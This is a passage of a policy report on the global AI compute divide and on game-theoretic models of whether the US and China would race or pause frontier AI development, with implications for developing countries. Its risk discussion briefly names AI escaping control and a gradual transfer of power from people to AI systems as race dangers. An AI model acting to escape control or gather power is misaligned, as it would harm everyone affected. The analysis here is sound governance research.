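# The Global North–South Divide in AI and Whether States Will Restrict Their Own AI Development

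## The divide in AI capability and the kinds of restraint

The Global North–South divide in artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap between the few countries that build the most capable AI systems and the many that buy access from abroad or go without. It matters for AI governance because any plan to slow or limit dangerous AI needs governments to hold back their own industries, and what each government would give up depends on how advanced its industry is. If countries stopped training stronger models, the United States might lose its lead, while Kenya might lose nothing today or might permanently remain a customer.

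### Leading states and follower states

"Global North" means the richer industrialised countries, and "Global South" means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The terms are more political than geographic. Australia, for example, belongs to the North. The South has 88% of the world's population, according to *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings.

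A country's wealth is a poor predictor of whether it builds frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Germany, Japan and France long led in scientific supercomputing, yet Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, describes their role in today's large AI clusters as marginal. Canada is also rich but builds no frontier model. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for AI safety diplomacy, writes that many such "middle powers" want a say in AI standards but lack the computing power to build rival models. The writer Dror Poleg added up the computation behind the frontier models in Epoch AI's database and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

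China therefore leads in AI while also speaking in diplomacy for countries that lag behind. It promoted a 2024 United Nations resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes both initiatives. Yet when it classifies the countries of the South, it treats China, the United States and the European Union as outside powers whose rules the South has to respond to.

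In this report, "leading states" means the United States and China, and "follower states" means all other countries, whether rich like Germany or poor like Malawi. "Developing follower states" are the follower states in the Global South.

### How wide the gap is

AI capability is usually measured by compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. A frequently repeated estimate puts 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the EU. The US and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's survey of known chip clusters in May 2025, but that survey covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's total cluster performance, according to the data page *US vs China*. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, warned that the Chinese figures count only verified systems and are lower bounds. The EU figure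 is less reliable. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank newsletter, gave it as "< 5%", while Miailhe's article has "about 5 percent", so an upper limit seems to have been repeated as an estimate.

Epoch AI has since published a better count. As the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records can show where most of them go next. In the October 2026 results, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The American share was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the yearly breakdown in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter. China received 18% of the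 chips by number, but they were weaker.

The 75% figure for the United States holds up, but 15% looks too high for China if it counts only chips located there. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented machines made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. Including them would raise China's share to very roughly 12 or 13%. The number of smuggled chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for those smuggled into China through 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit. ChinaTalk's earlier *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the country's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but only to within a factor of ten. Given these uncertainties, China's share can't responsibly be stated more precisely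 than about 10 to 15%.

The data for poorer regions are weaker. Brookings estimates that Africa and Latin America together have 3% of AI compute, and counts 32 countries, most of them northern, that host data centres specialised for AI. Unlike the figure for the American share, neither is supported by a second count. The 3% is plausible, however. If the United States and China have 82%, then Europe, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf, South-East Asia and everyone else share the remaining 18%. India, the most populous country, has only 1.6%, according to a Hindi-language explainer from the news site ABP Live.

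Counts of all data centres are a poor measure of AI capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the United States 5,427, more than ten times any other country. Cai and Guan also cite a commercial directory that lists 4,438 for the United States, around 500 each for Germany and Britain, 369 for China and about 260 for the whole of Africa. The directory puts Germany ahead of China, which is plainly wrong for AI.

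Companies also control many AI chips located outside their home countries. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they run data centres in many other countries. The Emirati firm G42 is to build the largest AI campus planned outside the United States, in Abu Dhabi, and operate it with American partners. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) draws the same distinction between location and control across 137 positions in the supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of these positions, while one is located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while four are located in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Hosting a position, or being home to the company that holds it, does not by itself give a government control. A follower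 state can still be home to a chokepoint, as Taiwan is with TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

Cheap electricity may give developing countries only a small advantage in producing compute. Michael Lokshin (2026) examined this with a trade model of 85 countries in the World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*. Hardware makes up most of the cost of compute and sells at world prices, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20%. Modest extra costs from unstable regulation, expensive finance or a lack of trust among foreign buyers can cancel the advantage of cheap power.

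Investment and model production show the same concentration. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI in 2025, of which $285.9 billion went to the United States, $12.4 billion to China and $5.9 billion to Britain, according to Stanford figures reproduced by Cai and Guan. The 23 to 1 ratio between the United States and China overstates the gap, because the private total excludes heavy investment by Chinese state funds. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for major Chinese companies. That ratio, between 7 and 8 to 1, is close to the ratio in compute. Companies made over 90% of the significant AI models in 2025. The United States and China were the main producers, and the other countries in Stanford's regional comparison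 made fewer than ten between them.

### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on suitable hardware, whereas users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Heffernan reports that in late 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models ranked high on public leaderboards. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models often handled the most text, helped by their low prices and open weights.

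Chinese models do less well on other measures. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the overall US lead over China at around 6.5 months, and that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. The think tank reasons that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers close roughly half of that gap by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, China's position depends partly on continued American progress.

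Open models appeal to follower states because nobody can switch off a model that a state has already downloaded. Closed models carry that risk. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its two newest models after a US government order. The order lapsed within three weeks, but The Indian Express' *If India wants to play ‘landlord’ in AI ecosystem* concluded from the episode that the countries that build the models can turn access on or off.

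Open weights still leave much of the gap in place. They let a country use models that were recently at the frontier, but do not give it the means to build the next ones. Cai and Guan point out that most developers of these models keep their training data secret, so a government can adapt a model for its own use but cannot independently audit it or change its core behaviour in any substantial way. Licences also differ. Meta's Llama licence restricts commercial services with more than 700 million monthly users, while the Chinese company DeepSeek imposes few conditions. Running a large model also takes chips and engineers, which most developing countries lack.

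Open-weight models also complicate restraint between the two leading states. If a comparable model can be downloaded for free within months, a government that holds back its own companies' releases gains little time unless the other leading state does the same.

### Differences within the South

Developing countries differ among themselves almost as much as they differ from the North. More than 95% of people use the internet in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, compared with 41% in Nigeria and 32% in Rwanda. Cai and Guan sort the countries of the South by their governments' capability, judged from infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and by their governments' priorities, judged from strategies, budgets and partnerships. They use only three grades of capability and deliberately leave out a "high" grade, because virtually no country in the South approaches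 the United States or China in every area.

| Type in Cai and Guan | Capability | What the government puts first | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Its own rules, computing infrastructure and international agenda | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Flexibility, through non-binding regional guidelines | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia |
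| Development-first | Low to medium | Farming, health, education and public services | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal |
| External-embedding | Weak | Ready-made rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Pacific and Caribbean island states |

India, at the top of this scale, has no frontier model of its own, but its government offers researchers and start-ups a shared pool of more than 45,000 AI chips, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Mint's *The great compute buildout* gives the consultants' estimate that India produces nearly 20% of the world's data but hosts 3% of data-centre capacity. Yet Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that much of the country's compute goes unused at home, which suggests that more chips alone will not close the gap.

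Kenya, where 35% of people are online, has a Microsoft cloud region and takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, but its government treats AI mainly as a tool for public services. A small island state such as Fiji has no AI industry or specialised regulators, and it bases its rules largely on templates written by others. A treaty to stop frontier training would require India to shelve its ambition to train frontier models, Kenya to trust that useful models will keep arriving, and Fiji to do little more than sign.

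Cai and Guan admit that their typology has imprecise boundaries. Singapore and the Gulf monarchies are high-income countries that fit awkwardly in the South, and South Africa changes type with the issue. They also describe China's programmes in terms close to the Chinese government's, but their sorting of countries does not depend on that description. The typology is a better starting point than any claim about what "the South" wants.

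### Four things a state might limit

"Restricting AI" can refer to at least four different acts, which restrict different parties. Restraint, in the strict sense, is a limit a state accepts on its own development or use of AI. Rules a state imposes on its own companies count as restraint, because the country gives up capability it would otherwise have had.

The fullest form of restraint is a limit on training frontier models. This could be a moratorium, an agreed halt for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met, or a compute threshold, a rule that applies once training uses more than a set number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For now, the burden would fall almost entirely on the United States and China. Follower states would give up only the option of building such models later.

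Limits on military use also bind the state that accepts them, but they do not restrict its models or its industry. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. Any country with armed forces can make this kind of promise, even if it imports all its AI.

Restricting release is a partial form of restraint. The government stops a company from offering a model to the public or publishing its weights, and the country forgoes sales and influence. But the developer can still use the model, including to build a successor. Much of the loss falls on users, both at home and in every country that would have bought or downloaded the model. Timing matters more for this kind of restraint than for others because no government can recall weights once they are published.

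Limits on selling chips or models abroad mainly restrict other countries. States usually impose them through export controls, which bar certain goods or services from going to certain foreign buyers without permission. One example is the US rule of November 2026 on chips for foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The exporting country loses revenue, but its own laboratories can keep training whatever they like, and if the policy works, the gap in AI capability grows.

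That last point gives a rough test for sorting the cases, which is whether the state's own developers and armed forces could carry on exactly as before. Some measures are hard to classify this way. Chris McGuire, a former US official, explains in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the American order of June 2026 was an export control aimed at users in other countries and foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic responded by taking its newest model offline for everyone, so for a few weeks the order also limited release at home.

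## Models of whether leading states will race or hold back

Most arguments about whether the United States and China would accept a limit on training frontier models borrow from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models can show what a government would have to believe for racing, or for holding back, to make sense, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

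### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or to hold back. A payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome, all things considered. The payoffs below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, who use them to set out the view they oppose. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

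| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A state's best reply is the choice that gives it the better result, given what the other state does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is A's best reply in both cases, and B faces the same numbers. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither state gains by changing course alone. The only equilibrium is for both to race, even though each gets 2 that way and would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a collective action problem, since both states would gain from shared restraint but each would gain more by racing while the other holds back.

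The game changes if mutual restraint is worth 5 to each state, racing alone 3, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone still 0. A now does best by holding back if B does, but should still race if B races. This game, called the stag hunt, has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. The name comes from a story in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

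The difference matters for diplomacy because a state that trusts the other's promise to hold back has a reason to break its own promise in a prisoner's dilemma, but to keep it in a stag hunt. Some heads of AI companies describe their own position as a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was inclined to support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

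### "Racing to the Precipice"

Most later models of an AI race derive from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety effort between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety effort wins. The winner's safety effort is its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

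Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 1, a rival's win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety effort s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it now runs a slightly larger risk. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams or more enmity (e) raise that chance, and a larger µ lowers it because skill then matters more than recklessness.

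The formulas change when teams know more about capability. The table applies them to µ = 2, where the spread in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
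| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

An unexpected result of the model is that more information can increase the danger. When all teams know each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead, whereas a team with no information has less reason to take risks. However, if both µ and enmity are low, full information can be safer than private information, where each team knows only its own capability. Under private information, extra teams reduce the danger when µ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race.

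The model has two features that favour racing. Teams choose once and can't respond to each other, and they never consider a disaster worse than losing to a hated rival. The model therefore excludes governments that would rather see a hated rival dominate than see humanity die out.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. Two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) or to pause. A state that pauses develops AI more slowly but has no risk of losing control of it. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

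For each state the contest can end in three ways. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whichever of them caused it. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on σ, a measure of uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With s for a state's own safety level and s′ for its rival's, the expected payoff is

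P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) between two equal states with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), each state wins half the time if both make the same choice. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. The formula gives the following payoffs for two costs of catastrophe.

| What the state and its rival do | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 3 |
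|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| The state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

The payoff for racing alone, for example, is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), since a safe loss is worth nothing at W = 1. When a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When a catastrophe is three times as bad (C = 3), each state does better by pausing if the other pauses and racing if the other races, so the game is a stag hunt.

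The switch comes where racing against a pausing rival stops paying. A state prefers to pause if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × P(lose) − 1,

where s is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and P(lose) is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. With the values above, the threshold is 1.59. A second threshold, at 8.86, marks the cost above which a state should pause even if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues call the range below 1.59 "Preemption", the range between the thresholds "Trust" and the range above 8.86 "Safe Harmony". When one state is ahead there can also be a fourth situation, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it.

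The model's pause is closer to an agreement to race slowly and with perfect safety than to what most people mean by a moratorium. One of the two states still eventually wins superintelligence, and the payoff of 0.50 is each state's even chance of being the winner. The model does not include a value for a halt that left neither state with superintelligence, which could be worth more or less than 0.50 to them.

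Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C, the cost of catastrophe, are rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, American opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit and the safety institutes that followed. These show that concern spread, but they are weak evidence that either leading state puts C above the threshold, because signing a declaration or opening an institute to test models requires little of a government.

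### From one game to the other by argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section into a stag hunt. They do this without a formula, by keeping the same four outcomes and revising the payoffs as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view in favour of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
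| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The payoff of a mutual race falls because a race adds several dangers at once. These include AI that escapes control, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a collapse brought on by successive disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems. Technical work on alignment, which aims to make AI do what its designers intend, addresses only the first. A race also weakens that work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and finding out that a model is dangerous does little good if competition keeps the government from stopping.

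In this model, racing alone has a lower payoff because AGI may not bring what AGI's advocates call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. A state might need to be many steps ahead to gain that advantage, and a rival could steal its AI model or sabotage its data centre first.

The last revision makes the game a stag hunt by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Before it, racing alone and holding back together are both worth 3, so a state whose rival holds back has no reason to prefer either. The value rises because cooperation is supposed to reduce the dangers and might ease tensions between the states. But much of that benefit depends on verification and enforcement that the two states would first have to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge that only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Their table shows clearly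 what someone has to believe to see a stag hunt but, unlike the formula of Roussel and colleagues, not how strongly they have to believe it.

### Rivals that can watch and respond

In the models above, each side chooses once, but governments can watch each other and change course, which makes more kinds of agreement possible. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rivals that choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from zero to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than full speed. There is no danger until the more advanced rival exceeds what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both rivals' profits. The rivals are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

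One model compares racing at full speed with "pacing", in which both rivals keep their AI development level with safety research. If the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria.

A company's profits grow at rate α as it advances and shrink at rate β as its rival advances. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each gains extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β), which is the lower boundary. When the rate of disaster is below it, both do better by racing than by pacing, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α in growth, which is the upper boundary. When the rate of disaster is above it, slowing down for a while is the better choice whatever the rival does. With α = 2, β =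 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because keeping pace with it then sacrifices little growth.

Rivalry has a different effect here than in *Racing to the Precipice*. If the danger above the safety line is constant, greater rivalry (a larger β) lowers the point at which pacing becomes possible, because rivals who both race cancel more of each other's gains. Hostile rivals may therefore gain more from a truce, if each can see what the other is doing.

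Secrecy makes pacing harder because a state that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. With the values above and a constant disaster rate of 0.6, pacing is still sustainable if detection takes up to 0.09 units of the model's time. At a rate of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.61. The units are arbitrary, but the ratio shows that an agreement can tolerate much slower detection when both sides face a graver danger.

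In the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add each side's doubt about whether the other is a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is middling, the two may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. If it is high, the chance that two rational rivals race forever becomes very small. At middling levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first destroy an agreement, because each side would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe again only when monitoring is faster still.

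This qualifies the earlier warning from Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing how capable a rival is can be dangerous in a contest where nobody can respond to that knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh examine knowledge of whether a rival has stopped or is still advancing. An agreement needs that kind of information, and inspectors might be able to supply it while revealing little else.

### What the results depend on

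The threshold formula of Roussel and colleagues allows one assumption to be changed at a time. The starting point is again two equal states in a winner-take-all contest.

| Assumption changed | Cost of catastrophe above which a state answers a pause with a pause |
|---|---|
| None | 1.59 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.93 |
| The winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.81 |
| Technological uncertainty is 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.76 |
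| One state leads by 0.1 | 0.39 for the leader, 2.79 for the trailing state |

A state's choice depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be and how likely it thinks one is. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously as an outcome would probably put C far above 9 and, under the model, should then pause even if a rival races. Governments that race presumably think the risk is much lower than 15%, or don't think about it in these terms at all. Governments may also disagree about C, and an agreement then depends on the one that fears catastrophe least. If one state puts C at 3 and the other at 1, the less worried state races whatever the other does, and the more worried one then does better by racing too.

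States have less reason to race when winning is worth less relative to losing. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the prize, the threshold falls by about half. Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also lowers the threshold, because cutting corners then gives less assurance of victory.

In this model, two states can most easily agree to pause when neither is ahead. For scale, racing against a pausing rival is worth as much as a 0.15 lead. A lead of 0.1 makes the leading state much more willing to pause but the trailing state much less willing, and a mutual pause needs both. With a lead of 0.3, the leader would pause even against a racing rival, while the trailing state would keep racing unless it put C above 3.9. Nobody has converted the American lead over China, which recent estimates put at about half a year, into the model's units.

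Trust matters most between the two thresholds, where a pause is worthwhile only if a state thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. The more the state fears catastrophe, the lower that probability can be. The payoffs imply a minimum of 79% at C = 2, 48% at C = 3, and 20% at C = 5.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examines how long verification could sustain an agreement to pause AI development. In the paper's example, the trailing power is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader halts, the trailing power loses that source and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster the trailing power could reach the frozen frontier by secretly restarting. After a 24-month pause, it would need only 5.7 months.

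The less time a state has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts until month 18.9, after which monitoring costs at least one side more than it gains from cooperating. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Verified safety research by both sides extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5. A trailing power with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

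Gan describes the scenario as illustrative, so specific dates such as month 18.9 are not a basis for planning. The more robust finding is that an agreement that freezes models but lets chips accumulate gets harder to police over time. Gan's model is also in tension with the result about leads, because a large lead gives the leader time to respond to cheating but gives the trailing state less reason to stop.

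### The case for racing

The strategic case for racing is strongest when a government is sure that its rival will race whatever it does. In the example of Roussel and colleagues, a mutual race carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If one of two equal states pauses alone, that chance falls only to about 12%, while the pausing state's chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%. Racing is therefore the better choice for that state unless its estimate of C is above 8.86.

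Governments may also care more about their relative position than about safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Under this definition, any country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and every country cuts safety work to the minimum. The paper justifies this by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and loss of control as a future one. The race follows directly from the definition, which has no term for catastrophe, but the definition could well reflect how security officials rank their fears. In a 2025 strategy paper on superintelligence, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

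Another argument is that racing is safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give the United States time for alignment work at the critical moment. Supporters add that researchers learn most about alignment from the most capable models, and that earlier AGI would bring earlier cures and growth. The model of Roussel and colleagues gives this plan some support. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and pauses while its rival races, the rival wins only 18% of the time and the chance of catastrophe is under 3%, compared with 15% when both race.

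Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply without a mathematical model in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see three dangers for a state that races: it may lose, it may provoke a war, and it may lose control of the AI. Aschenbrenner's plan has to avoid all three. The United States would need to build a long lead without provoking a Chinese attack, then choose to use that lead for safety, and then persuade or force China to accept its rules. Rendall et al. doubt that the current US administration would take even the second step. The "cash in" calculation also assumes that the state already has the lead, and leaves out the risks of the race that produced it.

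The danger of war is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues concede that two nuclear powers would hesitate to fight over data centres and that many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a signalling model to study how a leading state might avert such an attack by convincing its rival that it would not use a decisive advantage against the rival's sovereignty. This restraint concerns how a state uses its power, so a state could promise it while still racing to develop AI.

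The case for racing is much weaker without the assumption that the rival would race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain of this, but they think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of a Chinese state race. They find none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has loosened its own controls on advanced chips. Advocates of racing cite the roadmap to superintelligence that Alibaba's chief executive announced in 2025, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, but one company's plan doesn't establish what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop. The available evidence doesn't justify assuming that China will race whatever the United States does.

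A government also has options that a two-choice model leaves out. It can do safety research on its own and give away the results, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of an AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### States that have no move

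States that do not build frontier AI have no choices to make in any of these models. Roussel and colleagues limit theirs to two players because so few countries have the necessary compute and talent, and they expect that more players would shrink the range in which a moratorium is stable. *Racing to the Precipice* allows any number of teams, but all of them build AI. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies, and the "follower" in Gan's paper is the second-strongest AI power, which today is China. Rendall and colleagues focus on the two leading states, although they cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

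Leaving out the follower states keeps the mathematics manageable but affects the results. A catastrophe would harm every country, yet each leading state in these models counts only its own loss. The risk of catastrophe must therefore be higher for a moratorium to serve American or Chinese interests than for it to serve everyone's, although follower states would also have to weigh the benefits they might miss during the moratorium.

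The omission also makes a pause look easier to maintain than it would be. While two states pause frontier development, a third can keep buying chips and learning from published research, and it would not need to hide its progress if it had never signed the agreement.

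## Arguments about whether countries behind the frontier gain from restraint

Follower states are not part of the race itself, but they can choose whether to sign a limit on AI and whether to enforce it at home. A developing country has several reasons to refuse. Restraint might reduce its economic growth, make its present disadvantage permanent, and keep it dependent on foreign suppliers, and it would barely reduce the danger to the world. How good these reasons are depends mostly on what the limit covers.

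### How much growth is at stake

*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates what AI could add to the economies of Sub-Saharan Africa over ten years. For each sector, it multiplies the share of tasks AI can affect by the share of firms or workers using AI and the saving on each affected task, then adds up the results, weighted by sector size. About four-fifths of the region's jobs, many of them in farming, have little exposure to AI, and the adoption rate is below 10%. Under these conditions, AI would raise productivity by only 0.2% over the decade, compared with about 1% in Europe and the Americas. GDP would rise by more, 0.4%, on the assumption that firms invest more as productivity grows.

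In a second scenario, with high adoption, productivity rises 2.1%. Faster adoption adds 0.8 percentage points, better farming another 0.8, and the spread of AI to other sectors that now use little of it 0.3. GDP ends up about 4% higher, or nearly half a percentage point of extra growth a year. Schindler and colleagues say this scenario depends on government action. Around half the region's people lack reliable electricity, and 78% of firms report regular power cuts.

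The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (August 2026) covers all developing economies and is more optimistic. In its best case, AI raises their potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain) from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in the 2020s, and that of advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6%. Both estimates assume current rates of adoption, and the report cautions that they are highly uncertain. They are also averages for a decade that is more than half over, so they are better read as an indication of scale than as a forecast.

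The World Bank's press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) goes much further. It says AI could let developing countries do "in a decade what might otherwise take a century", provided governments quickly fix gaps in power, internet access, skills and institutions. Neither institution's growth estimates come close to that pace.

The estimates give a developing country good reason to want AI, but much less reason to oppose a cap on frontier training. Most of the gains come from wider use of fairly modest systems. Schindler and colleagues cite a text-message service that gave farmers AI-generated advice. Over one season, its users had 16.6% higher crop yields and 23% higher farm income than a matched group. The World Bank reports that Kenyan courts used AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators. Governments in lower-income countries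 overwhelmingly use predictive AI, which produces forecasts and scores and needs no frontier model. The bank advises most developing countries to adopt existing tools and adapt them to local conditions, because building frontier models is not realistic for them in the near future.

A cap on training stronger models would allow all of these uses to continue, but limits on chips, cloud services or open-weight models could end many of them.

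Developing countries would lose something even from a cap on frontier training. Cheaper models tend to follow the frontier within months, so a cap would also stop research that leads to tools poorer countries would use later. The loss would be greatest for countries that already have the power supply and the engineers to use better models. In countries where half the population has no reliable electricity, a better model is probably not the most urgent need.

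### Whether limits would freeze inequality

One argument against restraint is that it would freeze the present inequality in AI. If states agreed on a limit now, the United States and China would keep most of the world's AI compute and nearly all the frontier models, while latecomers would have promised never to build their own. Schindler and colleagues similarly warn that slow adoption of AI could lock in a productivity gap that is hard to reverse, though their warning is not about a treaty.

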